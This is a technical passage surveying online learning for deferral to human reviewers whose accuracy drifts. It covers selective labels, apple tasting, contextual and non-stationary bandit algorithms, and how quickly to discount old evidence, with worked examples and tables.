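Researchers in other fields met the same difficulty earlier. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased because only selected patients go on to have the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this version to Begg and Greenes in 1983.

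The operator of a deferral system is in a somewhat better position than the bail researcher, because the operator knows the deferral rule. A judge may release people for reasons that appear in no record, whereas the deferral rule uses stored features, unless staff can override it. But knowing the rule isn't enough. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when nothing relevant is missing from the data. When a model's score determines which labels arrive, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), each model update also changes the sample for the next one.

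Apple tasting is the theoretical model closest to incomplete learning. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem about a packaging plant, in which a learner looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) analysed this as a general learning problem. In deferral, tasting corresponds to consulting the reviewer, and a good apple is a case that the reviewer should get. If the reviewer's accuracy recovers and the system misses it, the system discards a run of good apples.

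Their main result shows how much more the hidden mistakes cost. Take a learner that sees every apple's true quality and makes at most M₊ mistakes by tasting rotten apples and at most M₋ by discarding good ones. The three researchers convert it into a learner that sees only what it tastes, and that learner's expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋).

If both numbers are 5 and there are 10,000 apples, the bound on mistakes is 10 with full feedback and about 452 with tasting feedback. Nearly all of the increase comes from M₋, the mistakes that give no feedback.

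Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give two examples that match the difference between falls and recoveries in the reviewer's accuracy. If every kind of apple is good except one, the learner tastes everything, makes one mistake on the bad kind and avoids it from then on. If every kind is rotten except one, a learner that discards everything never discovers the good kind. To find it, the learner has to taste apples that it expects to be rotten, and even the best learner's expected number of mistakes grows with √T. With full feedback, the two problems are equally easy.

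Most algorithms for apple tasting choose at random when to taste. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable method that doesn't use randomness, and bounds its mistakes at roughly √T for the classes of rules it can learn. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order in which it examines the apples. They find that for some classes of rules the number of mistakes still grows roughly as the square root of the number of apples, or linearly.

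These bounds compare the learner with a single fixed rule for telling good apples from rotten ones. A reviewer whose accuracy changes is harder to learn about, because the system may need to defer a kind of case today that it was right to stop deferring last week. Evidence from earlier deferrals goes out of date, so the system has to keep exploring for as long as the reviewer's accuracy can change.

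## Which online algorithms for deferral exist, and what do they guarantee?

A policy that keeps exploring can avoid permanently excluding a reviewer, but exploring costs money and causes errors. Three recent algorithms built for deferral handle this trade-off differently, and each has a proof that its regret grows more slowly than the number of cases. All three proofs rely on assumptions that fail when a reviewer's accuracy drops and recovers without warning.

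### Two arms and a budget

The simplest of the three, from *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024), has only two arms, the model and one human. The system has a total budget B for T cases, and each deferral uses some of it. Reid, Sühr and colleagues name three predecessors. Bordt and von Luxburg proposed an online model in which the machine only advises and a person makes every decision. Joshi and colleagues studied deferral over sequences of medical decisions, but their method needs a batch of clinicians' data in advance. Gao and colleagues worked on counterfactual risk minimisation for human-AI systems, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different policy would have done.

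The system estimates how well the model and the human will each do on a case with features x, and what the human will cost. It then acts on optimistic versions of these estimates. An upper confidence bound, or UCB, is an estimate plus a margin for uncertainty, and the margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. The system defers if

UCB(human) − (T/B) · λ · (optimistic cost) > UCB(model),

where λ is a price between 0 and 1. The price rises when spending runs ahead of the average allowance of B/T per case, and falls when spending is behind.

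With d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about (OPT/B + 1) · d · √T, where OPT is the total reward of the best static policy and B is the budget. The proof also needs a budget above roughly √d · T^(3/4), which is about 15,000 for 50,000 cases with 20 features. This figure is only an order of magnitude because the constants are unknown. In a simulation of that size with a budget of 8,000, Reid and colleagues still found that regret grew more slowly than the number of cases.

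Their motivation is a stream of cases that shifts over time, but their theory assumes that all cases come from one distribution and that the human's reward depends on the features in a fixed way. The benchmark is also a static policy. If the human's accuracy changes, the optimism helps only a little, because the human's margin grows only with the square root of a logarithm of time while the system keeps cases. With 20 features and a 5% allowed failure probability, the margin grows by about 5% between case 2,000 and case 10,000.

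The simulations also show when learning about the human helps. Reid and colleagues compared their algorithm with a rule that is given the model's expected reward on every case, defers whenever this reward falls below the best threshold, and ignores the human's skill. The algorithm had no significant advantage over this rule when the human was strong exactly where the model was weak. It did better than the rule when the human's skill was unrelated to the model's, because the model's weakness then didn't indicate where the human would succeed.

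### Many reviewers who come and go

Dang and colleagues allow a pool of reviewers whose membership changes from round to round. They also train the model during deployment, so each possible label is an action of its own. With n labels and nₑ reviewers there are N = n + nₑ actions, and keeping a case means choosing one of the n labels. A round has five steps:

1. The algorithm gives every action a score that is linear in the case's features, using one set of weights per action.
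2. It leaves out absent reviewers and shifts the weights of the remaining actions so that their scores add up to zero. This doesn't change their order.
3. With probability 1 − γ it takes the action with the highest score. Otherwise it picks uniformly at random among all available actions.
4. It observes the reward of that action, which is 1 or 0 for a label and 1 minus the cost for a reviewer, and divides the reward by the probability with which it chose the action.
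5. It takes a gradient step that lowers the scores of the other available actions in proportion to the result. If the weights have grown past a fixed size B, it scales them back.

The last step needs a surrogate loss because the number of errors changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. If action a earned the reward, the surrogate is the sum of max(0, 1 + score) over the other available actions. It is zero when all of those actions score −1 or less.

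The division in step 4, called importance weighting, corrects for the algorithm trying some actions far more often than others. With seven actions and a γ of 3.2%, the algorithm chooses each action except the most probable one about 0.45% of the time, so a success with one of them counts as about 221 successes. These contributions are rare and large, but their average is correct. If the action is right 80% of the time, its average contribution per round is 0.0045 × 0.80 × 221, or 0.80, the same as if the algorithm had tried it on every case.

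When more than two actions are available, the algorithm learns only from successes. A wrong label earns a reward of zero and leaves the weights unchanged. In the main experiments, a reviewer's cost is (error + 0.1)/1.1, where the error is 1 or 0, so a reviewer's wrong answer has a cost of exactly 1, earns no reward and also leaves the weights unchanged. If the favourite reviewer's accuracy falls, the mistakes therefore do not lower that reviewer's score. The score falls only when another action succeeds, and on cases where this reviewer is the favourite, the algorithm tries other actions only in its random rounds.

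### What the bounds assume

The main theorem bounds the expected regret by a constant times

(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3),

where ρ measures the size of the features. The abstract in the conference proceedings of Dang and colleagues gives the simpler form (n + nₑ) · T^(2/3), but the theorem in the revised paper depends more steeply on the number of actions. B = N is enough to represent the best scores for any single case, and ρ is at least √2. With seven actions, the factor in front of T^(2/3) is then over 180. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be larger than the number of cases until about six million cases had arrived. It describes how regret grows in the long run and promises little about the first 100,000 cases.

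The theorem also requires that one fixed set of weights minimises the surrogate loss in every round. One strategy is then best in every round, so static and dynamic regret are the same. If drift makes different strategies best at different times, this condition can fail. The paper's more general theorem adds to the bound the difference in surrogate loss between the best fixed strategy and the best strategy for each round. This difference can grow in proportion to T, and the bound then no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks.

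The condition fails in the running example because the reviewer's accuracy dips for a thousand cases. Suppose there are two labels, so there are three actions including deferral to the reviewer. The surrogate is smallest when the best action scores 2 and the other two score −1. The reviewer would have to score 2 for the first thousand cases, −1 for the next thousand and 2 again afterwards. A score that is linear in the round number can't take these values. Even a single lasting change in the reviewer's accuracy would break the condition.

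Dang and colleagues improve the rate to √T when the best action in every round has at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. They call this a concentrated-score condition. A label's score is its probability of being correct, and a reviewer's score is 1 minus the expected cost.

This condition rules out useful deferral. The labels' probabilities add up to 1 and a reviewer's score can't exceed 1, so a reviewer's score is never more than half the total. The best action must therefore be a label in every round. With 10,000 cases, the reviewers' scores can add up to at most about 0.01, so the reviewers must be almost always wrong or extremely expensive. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical low-noise regime and do not claim that it holds in their experiments. The T^(2/3) bound is the relevant one for a system with reviewers worth consulting.

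No algorithm can do better than √T regret in general, because the problem includes ordinary contextual bandits, for which √T is a known lower limit. EXP4, a general bandit method that keeps a weight for every candidate policy, reaches this rate for a finite list of policies but becomes too slow when the list is long. Dang and colleagues' algorithm needs little computation because its scores are linear.

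A stricter benchmark would make the guarantee more relevant to drift, but a benchmark can be too strict. If the competing strategy can change every round with knowledge of the outcomes, it can pick the correct label even when labels are pure chance, and every algorithm's regret then grows in proportion to T. Dang and colleagues also consider a benchmark with a separate strategy for each set of available reviewers (eight sets for three reviewers). They use the single fixed strategy in their main results so that the bound doesn't depend on how many of these sets occur.

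### Exploration that fades

In the T^(2/3) theorem, the exploration rate is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. The rate has to shrink because random choices at a constant rate would add regret in proportion to T. But as it shrinks, the system takes longer to detect that a reviewer's accuracy has recovered.

A simplified version of the running example shows how much this matters. The policy chooses between keeping and deferring, and it explores at the theorem's rate. It sends half of its random choices to the reviewer and has otherwise stopped deferring. The reviewer's accuracy then recovers from 70% to 90%. Detecting this change takes about 42 answers, according to the counting formula used earlier. The table assumes that the policy judges the reviewer only on answers given after the recovery.

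| Recovery happens at | Exploration rate | Cases until 42 new answers | Extra errors while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| case 2,000 | 7.9% | about 1,150 | about 110 |
| case 100,000 | 2.2% | about 3,900 | about 390 |
| case 1,000,000 | 1.0% | about 8,400 | about 840 |

In the first row, exploration reduces the loss from the missed recovery to about 110 errors, down from 800. By the millionth case, the loss from the same recovery is more than seven times as large. A policy that averages in all the old answers would take even longer to detect the recovery.

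### News stories and simulated reviewers

Dang and colleagues tested their algorithm on the first 100,000 stories of Reuters4, a collection of news articles with four topic labels. Three simulated reviewers each knew two topics perfectly and guessed at random on the other two. In the hardest setting, their knowledge drifted along random paths between a fixed start and a fixed end:

| Reviewer | Knows at the start | Knows at the end |
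|---|---|---|
| 1 | topics 1 and 2 | topics 3 and 4 |
| 2 | topics 2 and 3 | topics 1 and 4 |
| 3 | topics 3 and 4 | topics 1 and 2 |

Each reviewer's chance of being available started at 70% and also drifted. Over five runs, the reviewers were highly accurate on the stories the policy sent them, the loss stayed stable, and overall accuracy rose while the reviewers drifted.

The high accuracy on deferred stories is reasonable evidence that the policy tracked this drift, because a policy that kept using the reviewers' original topics would eventually have sent stories to people who were guessing. The rise in overall accuracy is weaker evidence. The algorithm starts with all its weights at zero and learns to classify the stories as it goes, so accuracy could rise even if it learned nothing new about the reviewers. Separating the two effects would require comparing it with a policy that stops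 updating the reviewers' scores partway through.

The drift was also very large and, on average, slow. A reviewer who lost a topic went from 100% accuracy on it to guessing among four topics, which is right 25% of the time. That is a drop of 75 points over 100,000 stories, or about one point every 1,300 stories. At least one reviewer knew each topic at both the start and the end. A radiologist whose accuracy falls by a few points for an afternoon is much harder to track.

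The exploration rate in this experiment was 10/√t, capped at one half, which is higher than the theorem's rate. It was 10% at story 10,000 and 3.2% at story 100,000. Over the last 10,000 stories, the policy made about 325 random choices among up to seven actions, or about 46 per action when everyone was available. That would be enough to notice that a reviewer had gone from guessing to near-perfect on a topic. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 70 answers on each side of the change, so 46 would be too few, even without splitting them among four topics. The experiment also replaced the theorem's gradient steps with AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the proof doesn't cover this version.

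In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues used recorded human labels from CIFAR-10H. They combined the annotators into three groups and added noise until each group was right on about 44% of photographs. The learned policy reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a rule that kept a case when the classifier was at least 50% confident and otherwise deferred to a random group. It deferred about 95% of cases, while the simpler rule deferred 55%. The policy's average loss was still lower, 0.395 against 0.413, because each consultation added only about 0.05 to the loss. The groups' availability and accuracy were constant in this comparison, so it doesn't test drift.

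### Correcting the reviewer's answer

Response-Aware UCB, the algorithm in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, learns how to use a reviewer's answer as well as when to ask for it. Montreuil and colleagues apply it to numerical forecasts. Write h for the model's forecast and M for the reviewer's. After a consultation, the final forecast is

M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. Suppose the model forecasts 10 degrees and the reviewer 14, and the system has learned that this reviewer exaggerates such disagreements by a factor of two. The correction is then −2 degrees and the final forecast 12. The algorithm must fix the function Δ before it sees the answer, but it sees the true outcome after every round.

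In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial with four coefficients. The algorithm fits one correction to each reviewer's own record and another to the records of all reviewers together, then mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that reviewer. It can therefore start from the shared correction when a reviewer is new and resume from the individual record when a reviewer returns.

Before each consultation, the algorithm calculates

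score = (model's expected squared error) − (reviewer's expected squared error after correction) − fee + margin for uncertainty.

The algorithm consults the reviewer with the highest score, if that score is positive. The model needs no margin because its error is visible in every round. The reviewer's error is harder to estimate because early losses reflect an unfinished correction. To keep these losses from distorting the estimates, the algorithm gives less weight to observations it made when it was very uncertain. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total extra loss from learning the corrections grows only with the logarithm of the number of consultations.

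The resulting regret is at most of order √T · log(T + 1) with high probability. It is measured against a demanding benchmark, which can use a different reviewer and correction in every round. But the proof assumes that each reviewer's best correction and the expected errors follow fixed formulas in the observed features. Accuracy may therefore change with the hour of the day if the hour is among the features. The assumption fails if a reviewer loses accuracy for a reason that no feature records, or returns from leave with new habits. An extension allows the formulas to be approximate, but it adds regret and requires the user to supply a bound on the approximation error.

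Unrecorded drift can also make the algorithm stop consulting a reviewer permanently. With one reviewer and one kind of case, the estimate of the reviewer's error and the margin for uncertainty change only after a consultation. Once the score is negative, the algorithm stops consulting, and only a change in the model's own error can make the score positive again. A dip in the reviewer's accuracy lasting a thousand cases might be too short to cause this, because the estimate averages over the whole record. A longer dip could cause it, and the margin, which is meant to encourage exploration, would then stay the same however long the reviewer went unconsulted.

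Montreuil and colleagues compared Response-Aware UCB with seven bandit methods on four data streams. The table shows average cost (squared error plus fees) for five of the seven. LinUCB, a standard bandit method, predicts each arm's reward as a linear function of the features and adds a margin for uncertainty.

| Method | How it treats old evidence | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
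| Response-Aware UCB | keeps all of it | 0.081 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 2.59 |
| SleepingLinUCB | keeps all of it | 0.085 | 4.61 | 4.03 | 2.66 |
| SharedLinUCB | keeps all of it | 0.083 | 4.90 | 4.02 | 2.64 |
| D-LinUCB | discounts older answers | 0.088 | 5.12 | 4.08 | 2.64 |
| CUSUM-LinUCB | restarts when a detector signals a change | 0.105 | 5.62 | 4.33 | 2.79 |
| GLR-LinUCB | restarts when a detector signals a change | 0.103 | 5.25 | 4.35 | 2.91 |

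Response-Aware UCB had the lowest cost on every stream, 2% to 12% below the discounted method. The other methods used the reviewers' answers unchanged, so the advantage seems to come mainly from the corrections. When Montreuil and colleagues gave two other UCB methods the same corrections, one of them matched Response-Aware UCB on three of the four streams and had a higher cost on Delhi.

The two methods with change detectors did worse on all four streams than both versions of LinUCB that never forget. This is weak evidence against forgetting when human accuracy changes. On the Jena and Delhi weather data, machine-learning models stood in for reviewers and stayed fixed throughout, although their accuracy could still vary with the weather. Forgetting discards useful evidence about a source that hasn't changed. Response-Aware UCB also consulted someone in every scored round on these two streams,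 so the test didn't cover the case where a system has stopped asking.

Restarts can raise an algorithm's average cost when the consultation fee is high. On the Jena data, Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee to 50 times its original level, at which the best policy was to consult very rarely. Response-Aware UCB consulted in 0.1% of rounds and had an average cost of 4.17. GLR-LinUCB had an average cost of 5.11, probably because it consulted again after each restart.

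None of the experiments described here had people answering live. Montreuil and colleagues used simulated sensors and trained models, and Dang and colleagues used simulated reviewers and recorded labels. Reid and colleagues also replayed answers that human participants had given earlier. Recorded answers can show whether an algorithm handles real patterns of human error, but not how people respond to the algorithm. For example, sending a person more cases may tire them, but it doesn't change their recorded answers.

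### Does deferral fit the bandit model?

With a fixed pool of reviewers, Dang and colleagues' problem is an ordinary contextual bandit with one arm for each label and one for each reviewer, although it fits that framework awkwardly in two ways.

A system that learns the correct label can use it to work out how its model would have done. Bandit feedback assumes the system lacks this knowledge, so an algorithm that treats the labels as separate arms has to find it out by trial and error.

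The trials are also harmful when the arms are labels. In the Reuters4 experiment, the exploration schedule requires about 6,100 random choices over 100,000 stories. At least four in seven of these are random topic labels, and a random label is wrong three times out of four. The algorithm therefore gives at least 2,600 wrong answers, or 2.6% of all stories, purely to gather information. These errors may be acceptable when sorting news, but no hospital would give patients random diagnoses.

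Both objections concern how the system learns about the model, and a different choice of arms answers them. Reid and colleagues make the model a single arm, so exploring never produces a random label. In the version they tested, the system observes how the model would have performed even on deferred cases. Montreuil and colleagues likewise observe the model's error in every round and explore only among reviewers. A reviewer's answers remain hidden until the system requests them. Learning about reviewers is therefore a bandit problem however much information the system has about its own model, and it is also the part of the problem that drift affects.

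## How quickly should old evidence about a reviewer be discounted?

A reviewer's answers from last month may no longer show how accurate the reviewer is today. Discarding them makes the system's estimate more current but also noisier, because it averages fewer answers. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Forgetting also affects exploration, because the system has to consult the reviewer again to replace the discarded answers.

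### Windows and discounts

A sliding window gives full weight to the latest τ cases and none to earlier ones. A discounted average multiplies the weight of every old answer by a factor γ, slightly below 1, whenever a new case arrives, so an answer that is k cases old has weight γᵏ. (This γ is unrelated to the exploration rate in Dang and colleagues' algorithm.) The weights of a long, complete record add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 answers' worth of evidence when γ = 0.99.

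Whether old evidence expires can depend on whether the window counts cases or answers. The greedy policy in the running example counted answers, so once it stopped deferring, its evidence never expired. A window covering the latest 1,000 cases empties after 1,000 cases without a deferral, which leaves the system with no evidence against the reviewer.

### SW-UCB and D-UCB

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two algorithms that combine forgetting with the optimistic estimates of UCB. Sliding-window UCB, or SW-UCB, works as follows when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

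1. It tries every arm once.
2. For each arm, it finds the N cases among the latest τ on which it chose that arm, and averages their rewards.
3. It adds a bonus of √(ξ · log(min(t, τ))/N), where t is the number of the current case and ξ is a constant.
4. It chooses the arm with the highest total.

Discounted UCB (D-UCB), which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed earlier, replaces N with a discounted count, the sum of γ^(t−s) over the past cases s on which the policy chose the arm. Its bonus is 2√(ξ · log(n)/N), where N is now the discounted count and n is the sum of these counts over all arms. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the window in SW-UCB as a discount of 100% on everything older than τ. D-UCB needs only running totals, while SW-UCB has to store the last τ actions and rewards.

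The bonus makes the policy return to a reviewer it has stopped consulting. With a window of 1,000 cases and ξ = ½, the value in Garivier and Moulines' simulations, the bonus is about 1.86/√N, where N is how many answers the reviewer or model has in the window. If the reviewer's average is 70%, the model's is 80%, and the window holds 200 of the reviewer's answers, then average plus bonus is 0.83 for the reviewer and 0.87 for the model, so the policy gives the case to the model. As the reviewer's answers expire, the reviewer's bonus grows, and the two totals are equal at about 130 answers. After that, the policy consults the reviewer about as often as one of those answers expires, so the reviewer receives about 13% of cases even though the model is more accurate.

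Under D-UCB, the discounted count of a reviewer who receives no cases shrinks by the factor γ with every case, so the reviewer's exploration bonus grows. At γ = 0.999, the bonus doubles about every 1,400 cases. The margin in Reid and colleagues' algorithm, which does not discount old evidence, grew by only 5% in 8,000 cases.

Replacing each random answer in the running example with its average gives a rough idea of how SW-UCB would do there with this window:

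| Cases | Greedy | SW-UCB | Always defer | Switch perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 113 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 205 | 225 | 300 | 200 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 1,600 | 912 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,905 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 1,100 |

SW-UCB starts deferring again about 200 cases after the recovery, so the delay adds about 20 errors instead of 800. It still does slightly worse than always deferring, because it makes about 100 extra errors by testing the model while the reviewer is better. A system that can check the model's answer on deferred cases doesn't need those tests.

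Garivier and Moulines' simulation resembles this example. It has three arms and 10,000 rounds, and one arm's success rate jumps from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and falls back to 40% at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB reacted quickly to the rise but was very slow to return to the previous best arm after the fall. Both forgetting algorithms spent much less time on the wrong arm.

### Choosing the window

Suppose a reviewer's accuracy p drifts steadily by v per observed answer, and the system averages the last w answers. Chance contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/w. The average also describes the reviewer as they were about w/2 answers ago, so it is off by about vw/2. The mean squared error is therefore about

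p(1 − p)/w + (vw/2)².

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

w = (2p(1 − p)/v²)^(1/3).

If a reviewer's accuracy is 90% and drifts by ten percentage points per 1,000 cases, v is 0.0001 and the best window is about 260 answers. The typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, is about 2.3 percentage points. If the system receives the reviewer's answer on only one case in ten, accuracy changes ten times as much between answers. The best window falls to about 56 answers, spread over about 560 cases, and the typical error rises to 4.9 percentage points.

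The table applies the formula to two of the measured changes described earlier, assuming that each decline was steady.

| Reviewer | Drift | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, every case observed | 10 points per 1,000 cases | about 260 answers | 2.3 points |
| Example, one case in ten observed | 10 points per 1,000 cases | about 56 answers | 4.9 points |
| Declining photo labeller, starting near 95% | 10 points per 100 photographs | about 46 answers | 4 points |
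| Long-term worker describing images | 1.3 points per 3,100 tasks | about 1,500 answers | 0.5 points |

A discounted average with γ = (w − 1)/(w + 1) has the same variance as a window of w answers and the same lag under steady drift, so a window of 260 corresponds to a γ of about 0.992. After a sudden jump, however, the discounted average moves halfway to the new level in about 90 answers, compared with 130 for the window. But after 260 answers the window contains nothing from before the jump, while the discounted average still gives those older answers about 13% of its weight.

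The formula minimises the error of the estimate, but that error matters only if it changes the decision to defer. An error of 2.3 points is harmless when the reviewer is ten points better than the model. It can lead to wrong decisions when the two are almost equally accurate, but those decisions reduce accuracy only slightly.

### What the regret bounds promise

Garivier and Moulines assume that accuracy jumps at most Υ times in T rounds and that the designer knows Υ. They recommend a window of 2√(T · log(T)/Υ), with which the dynamic regret of SW-UCB grows at most in proportion to √(Υ · T · log T). The bound for D-UCB is slightly worse. In the running example, with two jumps, this window is about 430 cases. It shortens the delay after a jump but raises the share of cases that go to the worse arm from 13% to about 19%.

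No policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The proof starts with a world in which nothing changes and a policy whose total regret there is R. If R is small, the policy rarely tests the worst arm, so there are long stretches when it hardly tests that arm at all. The proof then makes that arm the best one during such a stretch. The policy probably misses the improvement, like the missed recovery in the running example, and its regret in the changed world is at least a constant times T/R. Halving the regret in the stable world therefore doubles this minimum. Ordinary UCB, whose regret in a stable world grows only as log T, can have regret of order T/log T when an arm improves for a while.

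Besbes and colleagues limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. They call this limit the variation budget, V, and in each round they count only the arm whose expected reward changes most. For K arms, the lowest regret that a policy can guarantee is of order

(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in K. The lower bound comes from a sequence divided into batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is slightly better than the others, by too little for any policy to identify it reliably before the batch ends. The next batch draws a new best arm, so whatever the policy has learned is useless.

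The matching algorithm, Rexp3, restarts a standard bandit method, Exp3, after a fixed number of rounds and discards everything learned so far. Exp3 guarantees low regret against the best fixed arm (static regret), even when rewards change arbitrarily. If the batch of rounds between restarts is short enough, the best fixed arm does nearly as well as choosing the best arm in every round, so Exp3's guarantee also limits regret against that choice (dynamic regret).

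For a reviewer whose accuracy jumps once a week, both kinds of bound grow in proportion to the number of cases. If the reviewer handles 1,000 cases a week, Garivier and Moulines' formula for changes at a steady rate gives a window of about 170 cases. Ignoring constants, the regret is then at most about 8% of all cases, whether the system runs for a month or ten years. If accuracy jumped every four weeks instead, the figure would be between 4% and 5%. A system can learn to follow such a reviewer, but its average loss doesn't shrink towards zero as it handles more cases.

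The constants weaken the theorems further. The bound for SW-UCB contains the factor 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and a worse one. With the ten-point gap of the running example and a window of 430, the bound is more than 28,000 wrong choices in 10,000 cases. The bound describes how regret grows, but it doesn't help predict the errors of a particular deployment.

Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a bandit that can observe its reward in only F of T rounds. They prove that the best achievable regret is of order (K · V)^(1/3) · T/F^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Getting feedback in one round out of ten instead of every round therefore multiplies the regret by the cube root of 10, about 2.15. The typical error in the window calculation above rose by the same factor, from 2.3 to 4.9 points. Their bandit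 chooses when to observe, and every observation counts equally toward the limit of F. In deferral, however, observing the reviewer on a case the model would have kept also changes who answers that case.

### Reviewers who decline on one kind of case

A single average can hide a decline that affects only some cases. Take the moderator who is right on 95% of text posts and 75% of videos, with four text posts to every video. Suppose the model is right on 90% of text posts and 70% of videos. If the moderator's accuracy on videos falls to 55%, their overall accuracy is 87%, still above the model's 86%. A system that tracks only overall accuracy would keep deferring videos to the moderator, although the model is now 15 percentage points more accurate on them.

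D-LinUCB, from Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, discounts evidence separately for different kinds of case. It assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of features, with weights θ that change over time. For each new case, it does the following:

1. It predicts each action's reward as a·θ̂, where a holds the features of the case and the action, and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights.
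2. It adds a bonus, which is larger when the system has little recent evidence about similar combinations of case and action.
3. It takes the action with the highest total and observes the reward.
4. It multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by γ, adds the new observation and fits θ̂ again by least squares.

If the features record only the reviewer and the type of post, D-LinUCB keeps a separate discounted average for each combination of the two. When it stops sending videos to the moderator, the moderator's bonus for videos grows while the bonus for text posts stays small, so it then tests the moderator on videos again. The separate averages are less precise, though, because each uses fewer posts. If one post in five is a video, a memory equivalent to 260 posts holds only about 52 videos, and chance alone produces a typical error of about six percentage points. Richer features can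 let the system share evidence between types of post, but only if accuracy depends on those features in the assumed way.

Russac and colleagues compared D-LinUCB with an algorithm that adapts only after detecting a change. In a simulation of 6,000 rounds with three abrupt changes, that algorithm detected the first change in 95% of runs, the second in none and the third in 6%. It also detected nothing when the weights moved gradually. D-LinUCB and a sliding-window version adapted to both kinds of change with some delay.

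In a simulation based on advertising data, ordinary LinUCB had lower regret than the methods that discount old evidence before the changepoint at round 4,000, because it used all the evidence. Afterwards, its regret was much higher. Its early advantage fits the earlier comparison by Montreuil and colleagues, in which discounting usually did worse than keeping all the evidence.

The original guarantee for D-LinUCB was too optimistic. Russac and colleagues claimed regret of order T^(2/3), but later work found a gap in the proof, which the sliding-window and restarting versions shared. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, report that the repaired proofs give only T^(3/4). For 10,000 cases, that is 1,000 instead of 464, before constants. They also give a simpler discounted algorithm with a rate of

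d^(3/4) · P^(1/4) · T^(3/4),

where d is the number of features and P is the total movement of the weights. A version for yes-or-no outcomes, which suits right and wrong answers better than a straight line does, has the same dependence on d, P and T. The known lower bound is still of order T^(2/3). An algorithm called MASTER reaches that rate in T, but its proof requires the same set of actions in every round. In contextual deferral, the features differ from case to case, so the condition fails. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the optimal rate is possible there.

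### If nobody knows the drift rate

To use any of the formulas for τ and γ, an operator must know the number of changes or their total size in advance, which would already mean knowing a good deal about the reviewer. Formulas from different proofs also give very different settings. In the running example, with the model and the reviewer as the two features, Russac and colleagues' formula gives D-LinUCB a memory of about 1,360 cases, while Wang and colleagues' formula gives their algorithm a memory of about 220. Each formula minimises an upper bound on regret, which does not necessarily minimise the regret itself.

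The window calculation is less sensitive to mistakes. In the first example, halving the best window raises the typical error from 2.3 to 2.7 points, and doubling it raises the error to 2.9. A rough guess from the records of similar reviewers may therefore be good enough for steady drift. Some algorithms also adapt to an unknown drift rate, usually by restarting when they detect a change. Adjusting the discount continuously is harder, and Wang and colleagues leave it as an open problem because one observation per round isn't enough to update γ in real time.

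### Regular patterns

The lower bound of Besbes and colleagues depends on changes that nobody could predict from the past. A radiologist who is less accurate every Friday afternoon is much easier to track, but a sliding window can't use the pattern, so it reacts as late on the hundredth Friday as on the first. In Garivier and Moulines' second simulation, one arm's success rate rose and fell in regular cycles, and their algorithms tracked it only by relearning it in each cycle.

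A contextual algorithm can include the hour and the weekday among its features. If a reviewer's accuracy dips by the same amount every Friday, the weights don't change, so the system needs to discount old evidence only for changes that the calendar doesn't explain. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) points out that dynamic regret is usually the more meaningful measure for seasonal patterns.

### Changes that do not affect the decision

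If blurred scans lower both the model's and the radiologist's accuracy by five points, the variation budget grows, but the right decision stays the same. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) therefore measures only how smoothly the gap in reward between each arm and the best arm changes. Even abrupt changes in reward don't affect its regret rates if these gaps stay the same.

Another approach is to count only changes that cause substantial regret. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) credits Suk and Kpotufe (2022) with this idea of "significant shifts". If a reviewer falls ten points below the model for 20 cases, deferring to them throughout the dip adds about two errors, so a policy can ignore it. Over a thousand cases, it adds about 100. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* extends the idea to infinitely many actions, such as every possible threshold for deferral, when similar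 actions have similar rewards. Its algorithm achieves the best possible regret rate, L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for L significant shifts, without knowing L in advance.

With a very large pool of reviewers, the number of significant shifts can depend on the algorithm as well as on the reviewers. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) shows that an algorithm can trigger a significant shift by sampling too few good arms, even when no arm changes. The paper argues that algorithms that are optimal in a stable environment avoid this with high probability, because they sample enough arms to find a good one.

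## How can a change in a reviewer's accuracy be detected?

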